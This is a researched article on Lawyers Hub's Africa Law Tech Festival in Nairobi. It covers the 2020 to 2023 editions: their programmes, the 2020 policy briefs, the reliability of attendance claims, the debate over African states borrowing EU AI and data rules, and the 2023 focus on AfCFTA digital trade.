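# The Africa Law Tech Festival in Nairobi

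## Lawyers Hub and the first festival in March 2020

The Africa Law Tech Festival is a yearly conference on law, technology and digital policy. Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation founded in 2017 by the Kenyan advocate Linda Bonyo, has run it since March 2020. Lawyers, officials, technology companies and campaigners attend. The programme covers both legal tech (software and services for practising law, running courts or helping people get justice) and the rules that African governments write for data, digital identity, online trade and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of those rules begin at the African Union (AU), whose Commission drafts continental policies on data and AI for its 55 member states. Most accounts of the festival come from its organiser, its partners or people who took part.

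### Linda Bonyo and Lawyers Hub

Bonyo came to technology from immigration law. According to Koba (2022), in *Africa*, a profile for the news site We Are Tech Africa, she started out in 2010 at the CRADLE Child Rights Foundation, worked as a governance lawyer for Transparency International in 2013 and 2014, and then practised immigration law at Bonyo & Co until 2017. She told Waguma, in *Tech Shows the Way*, that she began learning to code in 2011 but soon realised programming was not her calling. The Benchmark, a Nigerian outlet, dates the Hub's founding to 2018, but Koba, Waguma and *Linda Bonyo*, a Stanford Law School speaker profile, give 2017.

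Descriptions of the Hub's purpose vary with the audience. Waguma describes a community space where lawyers learn digital skills, and which also does policy advocacy. According to Legal IT Insider's *TechCrunch features Kenya's Lawyers Hub*, Bonyo founded it to help startups comply with regulation and prepare to raise funds. The Hub does both, and in March 2021 it opened a 12-week accelerator for law startups at the pre-seed stage, before their first serious investment. According to Mutisi (2021) in *The Lawyers Hub Launches Accelerator Programme for African Law Startups*, the programme includes legal workshops, training in investor readiness and a closing day on which the startups show a prototype.

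Other programmes run alongside the festival. The Africa Digital Policy Institute teaches courses on AI, cybersecurity and data protection, and Africa Legal Innovation Week gathers legal technologists to discuss the justice system (Koba, 2023, *Lawyers Hub Supports Legaltech Innovation in Kenya*). The Hub also launched a membership body, the Africa Law Tech Association, whose founding members include the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox. Several of these are newer than the festival. According to the Hub's own profile at APC, an international network of internet rights groups, the Institute grew out of the 2020 edition.

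The policy work is older, and in 2019 most of it concerned identity cards. Kenya's government was building a national digital identity system, Huduma Namba, and had drafted a Huduma Bill to govern it. In July that year, Bonyo invited members of a Kenyan technology policy mailing list to discuss the bill with Mozilla and the Hub. Her message is included in a reply on the list, *This Friday* (May, 2019). A series of policy hackathons followed in September. These are short contests in which teams draft policy proposals or build prototypes for a set problem. Listings survive for the *Nanyuki Policy Hackathon on Huduma Bill 2019 & Digital ID*, the *Kisumu Policy Hackathon on Huduma Bill 2019 & Digital ID* and the *Eldoret Policy Hackathon on Huduma Bill 2019*, all between 13 and 21 September. The listings don't identify an organiser, but these hackathons were very probably Bonyo's, because *Linda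 Bonyo*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, credits her with an alternative digital identity bill developed through policy hackathons around the country.

Legal IT Insider also credits Bonyo with a contribution to Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 but does not specify it. She was one of many contributors, and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, described the law in its statement *Kenya* as a win for a broad group that included civil society and private companies. Her appointments at AU and UN bodies came later, as did the Africa AI Policy Lab, which Harvard Kennedy School's *Linda Bonyo* lists among her ventures.

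### When the festival began

The first festival took place in March 2020, though Lawyers Hub's *Africa Law Tech Festival* page wrongly dates it 2 to 18 June. The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE) published a preview, *All systems are a go for the Africa Law and Technology Festival* (2020), the day before the festival opened on 6 March. On 9 March, Ongeri and Onyando (2020) reported in *Ruby the Mediator* on a prize awarded at the festival the day before.

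A copying error would explain the June date. The same web page also gives 2 to 18 June for the 2022 edition, which matches the Hub's announcement in TheNigeriaLawyer (2022). For 2021 the page gives 5 to 9 June, a month earlier than the 5 to 9 July in the invitation from Bonyo (2021), in *Africa Law Tech Festival 2021*. The pandemic makes June 2020 less likely still. On 6 May 2020 the UN drugs and crime office's regional representative said that the next day would mark eight weeks since Kenya's first confirmed case of COVID-19 (de Andrés, 2020, in *PLEAD Laptops Handover Ceremony, Supreme Court of Kenya*). That puts the first case at about 12 March, just after the festival closed.

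The festival's last day is slightly uncertain. BAKE's *Recap of the Africa Law Tech Festival* gives the dates as 6 to 11 March but describes five days, ending on Tuesday the 10th. An event listing, *Africa Law Tech Festival 2020*, also ends on the 10th. BAKE's preview gives the 10th as the end of the festival but the 11th as the end of the conference. No write-up describes anything taking place on the 11th.

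Parts of the festival's format go back to 2019. According to Artificial Lawyer's *The Full List* (2019), a digital legal assistant called Wakili Companion won the Nairobi round of the Global Legal Hackathon in February 2019. The list doesn't name a local host. Ongeri and Onyando label one of the 2020 judges, Declan Magero, "2019 Judge", which only hints at continuity between the two rounds. The September policy hackathons look like a precursor to the drafting exercise at the 2020 conference. But no known announcement from 2019 mentions a festival, and later counts all start from 2020. Bonyo called the July 2021 festival the second edition, and Techweez (2023) called the 2023 festival the fourth.

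BAKE's preview described the festival as the first of its kind in Africa. It may well have been the first to combine a conference, contest, concert and awards, but it was not the first legal innovation event. The Hague Institute for Innovation of Law (HiiL) had already been running a worldwide competition for justice startups since 2012 and had an agent in Kenya by 2018, as Okal (2018) reported. Okal also helped organise a group called Nairobi Legal Hackers.

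### The programme, day by day

The festival opened on Friday 6 March with the academy, a day of teaching at the Sarit Centre, a Nairobi shopping mall. The Hub meant it partly for people without legal training. Sessions covered data protection, democracy and technology, intellectual property, digital identity and AI. Privacy International, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla, the Africa Legal Network and CIPIT, Strathmore University's research centre on intellectual property and information technology, contributed. BAKE's recap singles out a talk on consent by Liz Lenjo, an intellectual property lawyer.

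Saturday was devoted to the Global Legal Hackathon, which runs over one weekend in many cities at once. It was to run in more than 50 cities in 25 countries, according to *Idea Night Leading to the Global Legal Hackathon*, the Hub's notice for a brainstorming evening in February. Each city's winner sends a video to a judging panel, and the finalists then present in person, in London according to that notice but in New York according to BAKE's preview. The Hub's partners for the Nairobi round were HiiL, Omidyar Network and Moringa School, a Nairobi coding school. Magero, an investor, sat on the jury with Lenjo, the lawyer Modupe Odele, Cynthia Kasambuli of Moringa School and John Matogo of IBM East Africa.

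They chose Ruby the Mediator, a simulation game that takes players through a mediation. The team's reasoning was that lawsuits in Kenya are expensive and slow, and that people who understand the alternatives will bring fewer of them, which would shorten the courts' backlog. Wangari Kabiru, a mediator, spoke for the winners. Team Advocate Joi came second with a plan to translate laws by machine learning, and Team Kesi Bora third with software for managing civil cases. Other teams pitched:

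- a tool that turns social media campaigns into court cases by matching them with willing lawyers (Haki Warriors);
- machine learning that simplifies bulky contracts (Enfinite Solutions);
- a "legal credit score" for employers, which would draw on open-source information about job candidates (Team Upright).

That last idea would have fit poorly with the previous day's sessions on data protection, though Ongeri and Onyando record no objection to it. Ruby won the Nairobi round, according to their text, although their headline names it the winner of the global contest. No account covers how it did in the later rounds.

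On Sunday 8 March, International Women's Day, the Hub held a digital rights concert called "Online Safety for Her" at the Sarit Centre. BAKE's *Lawyers Hub to host the African Digital Rights Concert* listed the rapper Juliani, Red Acapella, Nadra and the KU Band among the performers. The subject was violence against women through technology, such as stalking, harassment, revenge porn, surveillance and the misuse of personal images. The organisers argued that such abuse pushes women out of political and economic life and makes them less free to speak. The concert's stated aim was to reach people who would never sit through a panel on digital rights.

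The Hub scheduled its Africa Law Tech Awards to coincide with the concert. VC4A's *Africa Law Tech Awards 2020*, the call for entries, listed eight categories. Entrants could nominate themselves, but the Hub's staff were not eligible. The public was to vote on a shortlist before the judges decided. Nominations closed on 25 February, leaving twelve days for the whole process, although the judging alone was supposed to take two weeks. BAKE's recap mentions the awards but names no winner, and no list of winners has been found.

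The conference began on Monday at the Radisson Blu hotel in Upper Hill with the drafting of the policy briefs. On Tuesday, speakers discussed the future of technology in law. Noordin Haji, Kenya's Director of Public Prosecutions, called technology a great tool for justice if people use it responsibly. Irungu Houghton of Amnesty Kenya stressed data protection, privacy and democratic participation. James Wamathai described how BAKE goes to court to defend the constitution, above all freedom of expression and of the media. Nearly all the first-hand reporting on the festival comes from BAKE's blog, which calls for some care because Wamathai was a speaker. The blog's coverage contains no criticism of the event.

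Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, was the festival's main backer. The amount it gave is not public. Its representative Robert Karanja said in 2022 that it was supporting the festival for a third year, so its support began with the first festival in 2020. The firm had its own interest in digital identity, one of the festival's subjects. Anderson and Odhiambo, writing for Omidyar Network during the pandemic, named Lawyers Hub Kenya among the groups through which it hoped to influence digital identity programmes in Africa. Waguma reports that Omidyar and Mozilla supported Bonyo's work on a model digital identity law.

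### The four policy briefs

The organisers split the participants into four groups for the drafting exercise and gave each group a topic. Two participants, Ongeri and Onyando, wrote the only account of the results in *Africa Law Tech Conference*, with one paragraph on each group.

The group on taxing the digital economy first noted that, for lack of data, nobody had settled what the digital economy in Africa consists of. It objected mainly to the "permanent establishment" rule, under which a country taxes a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. Large data companies often have none in the African countries where they earn money, so they can book their profits in low-tax jurisdictions, and the African countries lose the revenue. The group wanted new definitions to prevent this, training for tax officials in how online businesses work, and tax incentives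 for small e-commerce firms.

The Hub had already discussed this brief's subject at a meeting on 24 January, which Sugow and Wanyama (2020) described for CIPIT in *Lawyers' Hub meet up on 'Taxing the digital economy'*. Some panellists argued that taxes on young digital businesses hold back innovation, and others that the state should collect the tax it is owed from any business. The brief reflected both views, with tighter rules for multinationals and relief for small local sellers. The panel also asked whether developing countries have any real say in the international negotiations on taxing multinationals. This question is important because one country cannot easily rewrite the permanent establishment rule alone, but the account of the brief does not cover it.

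Digital identity and data governance came next. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and move data. Kenya and Nigeria, which both had digital identity systems, were well represented. The group worried about technical requirements, privacy, people the systems might leave out, and how little the public knew about its data rights. These issues were current in Nairobi, where the Hub had hosted a public discussion of the government's draft Huduma Namba regulations on 25 February, according to a KICTANet notice (2020). Any recommendations the group made are not on record.

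The migration group expected free movement across the continent to bring benefits, including better services, new skills and investment. It identified mistrust between governments and the citizens of other countries as an obstacle, along with tedious visa procedures, and called for policy on both. This summary contains little about technology, and Bonyo's background in immigration law may explain why migration was on the list.

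The AI group found a gap in legislation and low public understanding of the technology across Africa. Its example of a benefit was better surveillance, which it said reduced crime, improved services and raised the quality of life of many people from minorities. Ongeri and Onyando give no evidence for these effects. The group's support for surveillance also conflicted with much of the rest of the week. The concert's organisers had listed surveillance among the ways technology is used in violence against women, and Houghton spoke on privacy the next day. Anderson and Odhiambo, for the festival's funder, later warned that digital identity data could entrench government monitoring, and announced a grant to fight exclusion and discrimination in Kenya's system. A brief that recommended surveillance to help minorities would have needed to address that concern. No account mentions an exchange between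 the AI group and the identity group, although they were working in the same hotel on the same day.

According to Bonyo's profiles, including Clubhouse's *Linda Bonyo* from 2021, the Hub "developed key policy briefs for the African Continent" on these four subjects. No published text of any of them has turned up. The Benchmark credits the Hub's briefs with directly influencing legislation in several African countries, but it names no country, law or brief. Bonyo advised on the AU's data policy framework in 2021 and may have drawn on ideas from the conference, though nothing on record connects that work to it.

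### How many people came

Both attendance figures in circulation come from the organiser. Bonyo's Stanford profile gives more than 1,000 unique attendees and more than 20 African countries, numbers that Koba repeated in 2022. The Hub's announcement in TheNigeriaLawyer that year gave over 1,200 attendees from 20 countries. The Stanford figure covers the academy, hackathon, concert and conference together, so it includes an unknown number of people who came for the concert, which was held in a shopping mall. Bonyo's later IAPP profile uses a figure of 36 countries in a sentence about the festival, but on Clubhouse she had given that figure for everything the Hub convened in 2020. BAKE's bloggers, who attended the festival, gave no headcount.

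## The online edition of 2021 and the Africa-Europe AI dialogue of 2022

COVID-19 reached Kenya just after the first festival closed, and Lawyers Hub held the second almost entirely online in July 2021, with the theme "Digital Policy for Economic Growth". CIO Africa's *Lawyers Hub Kenya Launches Africa Start-up Law Accelerator* (2021) announced a virtual event, supported by Omidyar Network for a second year. By 30 June, the plan also included in-person networking in Kenya and Ghana, according to HapaKenya's *The Africa Law Tech Festival to take place as from 5-9 July* (2021).

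### The 2021 programme

Bonyo's Clubhouse profile and a notice on a European Commission portal both give 5 to 9 July, which confirms that the June dates on the Hub's festival page are a mistake. LawPavilion's *A WEEKLY ROUNDUP OF LEGAL & TECH EVENTS GLOBALLY* (2021), the only known account of the whole opening day, dates it to 14 July. That was a Wednesday, so a five-day festival starting then would have run into a weekend, while one starting on Monday 5 July would not. LawPavilion's reporter may have watched a recording or noted the wrong date. A late postponement is possible but less likely.

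The Hub divided the programme into six "summits":

- digital access and infrastructure;
- internet governance and content moderation;
- startups and digital trade;
- AI and ethics;
- digital identity and privacy;
- blockchain and digital currencies.

CIO Africa's earlier list had five and left out access and infrastructure. Masterclasses were to run on Zoom during the day, and panels on Twitter Spaces, a live audio service, in the evening. Organisers also planned fireside chats and dance workouts on Zoom, and networking on Clubhouse. Registration was free, and anyone who attended every masterclass would get a certificate from the Hub's Africa Digital Policy Institute.

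HapaKenya lists Kenya's ICT ministry, the telecoms company Safaricom, Amnesty International Kenya, Mozilla and the Tony Blair Institute among the "sponsoring partners", but gives no amounts. Bonyo's invitation also lists Twitter as a masterclass host, which gave a social media company a teaching role at a festival partly about content moderation. The festival's stated aims were more political than its theme. The Hub wanted cheaper internet access, an end to internet shutdowns, digital taxes that would not hold back small businesses, and intellectual property rules that would help Africa get vaccines.

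Bonyo opened the first day by arguing for unrestrained access to the internet and social media. Joe Mucheru, Kenya's cabinet secretary for ICT, called growth in the sector non-negotiable for a continent of over a billion people. Andrew Rugege complained that mobile internet was unaffordable and estimated that Africa needed $4 billion to connect people still offline. LawPavilion gives no basis for his figure. Ben Roberts of Liquid Intelligent Technologies thought access began with basic skills such as browsing. The data commissioner of Mauritius, Caullychurn-Madhub, said African countries had to go beyond passing data protection laws and take the issue more seriously if they wanted a place in the global market.

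LawPavilion's account of Bello Moussa's talk on 5G starts with the shortage and cost of radio spectrum, then turns into a long passage on American spectrum policy that contains a stray reference number. Most of that passage looks like text from a technical book, and Moussa probably never said it.

The best-documented session is a masterclass on courts during the pandemic. Edrine Wanyama and Anthony Kakooza taught it for CIPESA, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, and the Hub wrote it up on CIPESA's website. Some judiciaries had acted quickly. Kenya gazetted directions on electronic case management on 24 March 2020, less than two weeks after its first confirmed case. Nigeria's National Judicial Council issued guidelines for remote hearings, and Rwanda's judiciary had an online system for filing and following cases. According to CIPESA's *World Technology Law Conference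 2023*, which also mentions a Nigerian Supreme Court ruling of July 2020 in favour of virtual hearings, the class traced the legal basis for such changes to national constitutions.

Kakooza said that online courts spared people the trip to a courtroom and that judges who emailed their rulings got through the backlog faster. But only 26% of Ugandans used the internet in January 2021, so online courts were out of reach for most of the country. Kakooza suggested lower taxes on mobile data, which would help with access but not with the other problems the write-up raises. A judge on a video link finds it harder to assess a defendant's manner and may miss signs of torture. People in detention may feel too intimidated to speak freely. Digital case files also put the personal data of litigants and witnesses at risk, in countries whose data protection laws the write-up describes as weak.

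### What the 7,500 figure counts

The Hub later reported that more than 7,500 law and technology professionals took part in 2021. Its forecast, published in HapaKenya a week before the opening, was over 2,000 lawyers and 200 technologists, so the reported figure was more than three times the forecast. A free online event can grow that quickly, but the Hub has not explained what it counted as taking part.

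The 2021 figure of 7,500 could be a count of registrations, including people who signed up and never came. It could also be the sum of the audiences at separate sessions, which would count someone three times if they took a Zoom class in the morning, listened to Twitter Spaces that evening and joined Clubhouse the next day. Anyone could drop in on an open audio room for a minute, and the size of the audience would not show how many listeners were lawyers. A headcount in a hall has its own problems, as the 2020 concert in a shopping mall showed, but it includes only people who turned up. The rise from the Hub's figure of just over 1,200 people in 2020 therefore can't be read as sixfold growth. A count of different people who attended at least one session would be a better comparison, but none is public.

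The French development agency, the Agence Française de Développement (AFD), nonetheless repeated the number in *Economic development, digital trade and democracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), its notice for a conference it was hosting. PC Tech Magazine also printed it in *Lawyers Hub Will Gather a Wide Array of Players* (2023), next to a figure of over 2,000 attendees from 40 countries, but did not explain how the two relate.

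### The plan for June 2022

AI had been one of four drafting topics in 2020 and one of six summits in 2021. In 2022 the Hub built the whole festival around it, under the title "Africa-Europe Artificial Intelligence Policy Dialogue". In February, HapaKenya's *Lawyers Hub Kenya announces 2022 LawTech Festival dates* (2022) gave the festival dates as 5 to 18 June, but the version in TheNigeriaLawyer gives the start date as 2 June.

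The organisers had run their previous festival mostly on Zoom, but they planned this one for nine cities over two and a half weeks. It was to open in Nairobi with a digital rights concert and a two-day conference. Delegates would then go to Paris for a policy hackathon meant to produce an AI policy roadmap for Africa. The plan also included policy dialogues in Accra, Cape Town, Lagos, Geneva, Brussels and London, and a visit to re:publica, a large Berlin conference on digital society.

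Bonyo went to Europe because African policymakers, lawyers and startups needed to understand the context in which Europe makes its laws. She held a session in Berlin with Fadia Elgharib. re:publica's notice for the session, *Meet the AfricaLaw Tech Festival!*, proposes that Africans look at Europe's infrastructure, technology companies and policy process as well as its finished laws, and that civil society groups on the two continents form alliances.

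The announcement gives two reasons alongside Robert Karanja's statement that Omidyar Network was proud to support the festival for a third year. First, African countries had adopted more data protection laws since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and they needed somewhere to compare experiences while they developed these frameworks. Second, there were growing calls for accountability, especially of social media companies that rely on AI. It isn't clear how much of this was Karanja's own reasoning, because the Berlin notice makes the GDPR point in very similar words.

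### Which parts took place

The Nairobi conference went ahead. Alfred Olufemi reported on the festival and its keynote for the news site Africa Legal (*Regulations needed for AI*). PC Tech Magazine published a photograph, supplied by the Hub, of a 2022 panel in Nairobi. No known report describes the concert.

The evidence for the Paris meeting is good, but almost all of it predates the event. AFD announced a full day at its headquarters on 14 June, also open to an online audience. Lawyers Hub's *AFRICA LAW TECH FESTIVAL 2022 "Policy Dialogue on AI" (Paris, France)*, an invitation-only booking page, lists two days there, 13 and 14 June. According to Bonyo's later IAPP profile, the festival convened in Paris, Brussels and Berlin in 2022. There is little reason to doubt that the Paris meeting took place, given how established AFD is as a host, though no participant seems to have published an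 account of it.

The Berlin event consisted of two sessions at re:publica, another organisation's conference, so it was smaller than "convened" suggests. The programme lists a meet-up with the festival, described as "on tour", and a conversation between Bonyo and Frederike Kaltheuner. According to re:publica's *Tech Policy in Africa*, the two were to compare African and EU approaches to data governance, AI, cryptocurrencies and competition. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for Bonyo's participation.

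Bonyo's profile is the only evidence that the Brussels dialogue took place. For Geneva, London, Accra, Cape Town and Lagos, the only evidence is advance publicity. The Geneva and London dialogues probably never happened, because the profile omits them when there was every reason to include them. The profile covers only the European stops, so it doesn't show whether the three African dialogues took place.

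### The missing roadmap

The roadmap was the only concrete product the 2022 festival promised. A call for hackathon participants, headed "AI Policy Directions for Africa", asked them to explore uses of AI in areas such as digital trade and the running of elections. That task is less specific than drafting a policy for a continent, and the call doesn't mention a roadmap.

No published roadmap has turned up. Lawyers Hub's list of its own publications, *Legal Research & Analysis*, shows 13 items from 2019 onwards but not the roadmap. The list may be incomplete, since the same page advertises more than 20 reports. Lawyers Hub's *5 Years of AI Regulation in Africa* (2024) is better evidence, because it is a history of the subject the roadmap was meant to cover. Its review of 2022 discusses startups, financial technology and national strategies. Its chapter on continental initiatives goes from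 the AU's data policy framework of July 2022 to a draft from the AU's development agency in February 2024. Neither part mentions a roadmap from Paris, though this was the obvious place to mention one if the Hub had finished it.

Two other documents are easy to confuse with it. The AU's development agency issued its own white paper and roadmap on AI, with support from the Canadian research funder IDRC. The Hub also planned to launch a report on AI in African justice systems in November 2022, according to ellak.gr's *The Africa Legal Innovation Week* (2022). That report came out, but it deals with courts.

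### Franceschi's keynote

Luis Franceschi, a senior director at the Commonwealth Secretariat and the founding dean of Strathmore University's law school in Nairobi, gave the keynote. Olufemi reports it in enough detail for readers to follow the argument.

Franceschi began with the huge amounts of data that sensors, phones and social networks produce. He expected global data traffic to reach 163 zettabytes by 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). This growth contributes to improvements in AI, which could help with some of Africa's most pressing problems. But data and AI together also make pervasive surveillance possible and give whoever controls them a way to influence how citizens behave. Both harm society as well as individuals.

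He concluded that technology could not be governed separately from the people and organisations that use it. He wanted a framework that also covered skills, institutions and norms, which regulators would support with ethical principles and sector-by-sector regulation. The principles were autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reached its decision. He wanted these combined with respect for the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

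The last and contentious step was Franceschi's advice that African states embrace the EU's frameworks, since several countries were struggling to draft AI laws for a complex and changing technology. He pointed to the GDPR, which he said countries had copied "everywhere from California to India", and to the AI Act, then still a proposal. An AU working group on AI might have offered an African alternative, but it had produced little that was widely known.

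This step is weaker than the ones before it. The fact that many governments copied the GDPR shows that it is easy to copy, but is little evidence that it protects people in those countries. He also praised the AI Act for regulating the whole field at once, though he had just recommended regulating sector by sector. In June 2022 nobody could know how the Act would work in Europe, let alone in Kenya.

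### Should African states borrow EU rules?

A better case for borrowing comes from the Berlin session. Its notice describes the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU, and cites as evidence the data protection laws and authorities that African countries had set up since 2018. Bonyo and Elgharib expected the AI Act to reach African policy and courts in the same way. If they were right, African governments could not avoid the Act's influence and would do better to study it early. They could also build on existing data protection law. Lawyers Hub found in 2024 that this was usually the only law in force that governed AI in African countries, and that 25 of them gave people at least limited protection against some automated processing. A country with a GDPR-style law and a regulator could extend both to AI.

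The main objection is that EU rules presume regulators and markets that many African states don't have. The 2024 report warns that weaker governance structures on the continent will magnify the damage AI does. It also cites the concern that multinationals own most of the data Africans generate and keep their infrastructure elsewhere, so regulators can't reach much of what they would want to inspect. It concluded that frameworks from the Global North "should only serve to provide a structure", and that African countries should borrow from them selectively. The Hub's 2026 report with AFD found that institutions were still short of money and skills and that enforcement was uneven, according to TechTrendsKE's *Lawyers Hub Report Tracks Africa's Growing Influence in AI Policy* (2026).

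By August 2024, African countries had not followed Franceschi's advice. None had a dedicated AI law, and the closest Lawyers Hub found was legislation in Mauritius on AI in financial services. That legislation fits his call for sector rules better than his call to follow the EU.

The shortage of regulators is a weaker objection than it looks, because any ambitious law would need inspectors and a budget, including an AI act written from scratch in Nairobi. It is a good reason to start with a few duties that a small office can enforce, some of which could come from the EU's text. The lack of market power is harder to solve. The EU can threaten to shut a company out of a market that few companies can afford to lose. Most African states can't do that on their own, and copying the EU's wording won't give them that leverage.

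## Digital trade and the African free trade area, 2023

African countries would have more of that leverage if they acted as one market. In 2023 Lawyers Hub devoted the festival to the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), an AU project that could create such a market by removing trade barriers between African countries. Governments signed the founding agreement in Kigali in March 2018. It came into force on 30 May 2019, and trading under it began on 1 January 2021, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA DIGITAL TRADE FORUM CLOSES IN LAGOS WITH EIGHT CALLS TO ACTION* (2026). allAfrica's *Somalia Formally Joins AfCFTA to Drive Continental Trade Growth* (2026) reported that Somalia became the 50th country to ratify the agreement in September 2026.

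The festival's theme was "Digital trade: Accelerating AfCFTA for a single digital market". Negotiators were still working on the agreement's Protocol on Digital Trade when the delegates met.

### Why a digital market needs identity, payments and data rules

Lower tariffs do little for a business that sells services over the internet. *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* (Chitongo, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design studio in Harare that gets an order from a company in Nairobi. The studio must first check that the company exists and that its contact has the authority to sign. Then it needs a bank or payment provider that can move the money from Kenya to Zimbabwe, at an exchange rate and fee the studio knows in advance. The Pan-African Payment and Settlement System supports such payments in local currencies, but only through participating institutions, which may not include the studio's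 bank.

Data rules matter once the work involves personal data. If the Nairobi company asked the studio to run a mailing list of Kenyan customers, the studio would have to know whether Kenyan law let it take the list to Zimbabwe. If a country required local storage, the studio would have to rent a server there, and a seller with customers in ten such countries might need ten servers.

*The AfCFTA Digital Protocol* (Kugler, 2024) describes the finished protocol's 52 articles, which cover electronic contracts and invoices, digital identities, payments and cross-border data. The protocol favours the free flow of data and stops states from demanding a company's source code as a condition of market access, with exceptions for public policy and national security. States must also pass laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity. Kugler reports that 33 of 54 African countries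 had data protection laws and only 28 had consumer laws that applied to online transactions. Without data protection laws in every country, data could move freely to places where it isn't protected.

Critics worry that free data flows will mostly help the foreign technology companies that already dominate African markets, and that the source code rule will block technology transfer. The United States had promoted free data flows for years but withdrew its position in World Trade Organization (WTO) talks to keep room for its own policies. An annex on rules of origin was to define African-owned firms and platforms so that the protocol could favour them. That might help them with customs duties on digital products, but it would not obviously change who gains most from free data flows.

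The AU adopted the protocol in February 2024 and its eight annexes a year later. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect, and Chitongo found no date of entry into force in the AU's treaty register in early December 2026. In September 2026, the AfCFTA was still counting on Ghana and Kenya to help secure the first ratifications of its key protocols, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026).

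### From Cape Town to the Sarit Expo Centre

The Hub held smaller events before the festival. Techweez lists "pre-festivals" in Cape Town in March and in Paris and Brussels in May. Lawyers Hub's festival page dates the Cape Town event, "GPT-4 and the Law" at the University of Cape Town, to 3 April. April is more likely, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only in mid-March and Bonyo's team was in South Africa on 31 March to visit the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, which was discussing its part in the festival. No description of the Paris and Brussels meetings was found.

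The festival took place on 11 and 12 July at the Sarit Expo Centre in Nairobi, with an online option. The Hub's page gives 12 and 13 July in its list of past editions but 11 and 12 July in its notes on partners. The earlier dates are right, since Tania describes going with a student club on 11 July in *Exploring the Intersection of Criminal Justice and Technology*, and CIPESA's calendar entry, *The Africa Law Tech Festival 2023* (2023), also gives 11 and 12 July.

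The organiser gives attendance as over 2,000 delegates from more than 40 countries, but this is not a count of attendance in July 2023. Before the festival, Techweez reported the 2,000 as a forecast, and PC Tech Magazine gave both figures for earlier years. Afterwards, Research ICT Africa's *Transforming Africa's digital landscape at the Africa Law Tech Festival 2023* gave them as the festival's annual attendance. Tania applies the 2,000 to 2023 but mentions participants from over 20 African countries. That number of countries is plausible, since the officials alone came from 13.

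The fullest independent account is Kabando's *Digital trade and AI regulation dominate Africa Law Tech Festival, 2023* (2023). The programme had five summits, on e-commerce, data flows, digital infrastructure, climate and trade, and AI in business. The opening speakers complained that there was little African venture capital and that fewer than 10% of startups in Kenya were "actually African". Kabando does not source or define this figure, which could refer to founders, owners or investors. The speakers also argued that Africans could not trade successfully within the continent without freedom of movement, a point the migration group had made at the first festival.

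### The officials and Gill's proposal

More public office holders took part than appear in the first festival's recorded programme. The panel on legislation for digital trade had five members of parliament: Thoko Tembo and Susan Dossi from Malawi, Sam George from Ghana, Nusrat Hanje from Tanzania and Damian Boeselager from the European Parliament. Legislators matter to a trade protocol because parliaments have to turn it into national law. Data commissioners Immaculate Kassait of Kenya and Patricia Poku of Ghana discussed possible alliances in digital trade.

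A session on doing business across Africa brought together the presidents of ten national bar associations, seven of them from French- or Portuguese-speaking countries. The vice president of the Tanganyika Law Society and the chief executive of the East Africa Law Society joined them. Kabando lists these officials but reports almost nothing of what they said, so it is unclear whether they agreed on anything.

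Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave the keynote and launched the hackathon. He proposed a body to govern AI and protect human rights. Kabando gives the proposal one sentence and does not explain what powers the body would have or whether states would have to obey it. The UN has since created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it is a forum for discussion, not a governing body.

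### The partners and what they contributed

No public source gives how much any partner paid. Kabando names Mozilla, Luminate and AFD as the Hub's partners in running the festival since 2020, though AFD's earliest known role is the Paris meeting of 2022. The Hub lists more partners on its page, but for most it says only that they "contributed". The table combines these lists with the sessions that Kabando and Research ICT Africa describe.

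| Partner | Known contribution in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla | Alice Munyua, who leads its Africa programme, spoke at the opening |
| Luminate | Named as a partner; nothing more specific on record |
| AFD | Named as a partner; nothing more specific on record |
| GIZ, the German development agency | Masterclass on what businesses could expect from the protocol; an opening speaker, Salome Eggler |
| Open Society Foundations | Session on taking data rights to court, with reviews of notable cases |
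| Co-Develop, a fund for digital public infrastructure | Co-hosted a breakfast workshop; an opening speaker, Robert Karanja |
| Datasphere Initiative, a data governance organisation | Workshop on cross-border sandboxes |
| iNTAKA | A key role in the Cape Town event |
| Kenya's data protection office | Its commissioner on a panel; staff who told students about jobs there |
| Law Society of Kenya | Professional development credits for Kenyan lawyers who attended; its president as a speaker |
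| McCourt Institute | Listed as a contributor, without details |
| Centre for Human Rights, Pretoria | Listed as a contributor, without details |

Omidyar Network, the main backer of the first festival, appears in neither list. But its former representative Karanja attended on behalf of Co-Develop, and Luminate is another of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisations, so the festival still had links to its original funder.

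### Gillwald and Hlomani on trust

Alison Gillwald, executive director of the think tank Research ICT Africa, argued on the first day that the free trade area could correct some of the uneven development within Africa and between Africa and the rest of the world. She said states would first have to address basic deficits, including in data governance, which had to cover non-personal as well as personal data.

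This matters in practice because data protection laws cover only personal data. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for data* gives the example of mobility data, the records of how people and goods move, which freight companies use to plan routes and city planners use to find bottlenecks. A lorry's location is information about a vehicle, but it can also show where the driver lives and sleeps. A company that wants to send such records abroad may not know which rules apply, and a country that has only a data protection law has rules for only some of the data.

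Gillwald also wanted the public to know more about data policy, because a single market would need people's trust. She accepted that data sovereignty, a state's control over data from its territory, was crucial. But countries differ in infrastructure and skills, and she thought they should recognise their bottlenecks and cooperate to protect their citizens from unchecked technology.

Her most contentious remark, reported by Kabando but not by her own institute, was that it was unprogressive for the AU to adopt WTO policy when it could rely on a more transparent framework founded on trust. Kabando doesn't identify the policy. It may be the WTO's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which, as Kugler notes, inspired a similar clause in the protocol. The protocol also takes its wording on exceptions from WTO treaties.

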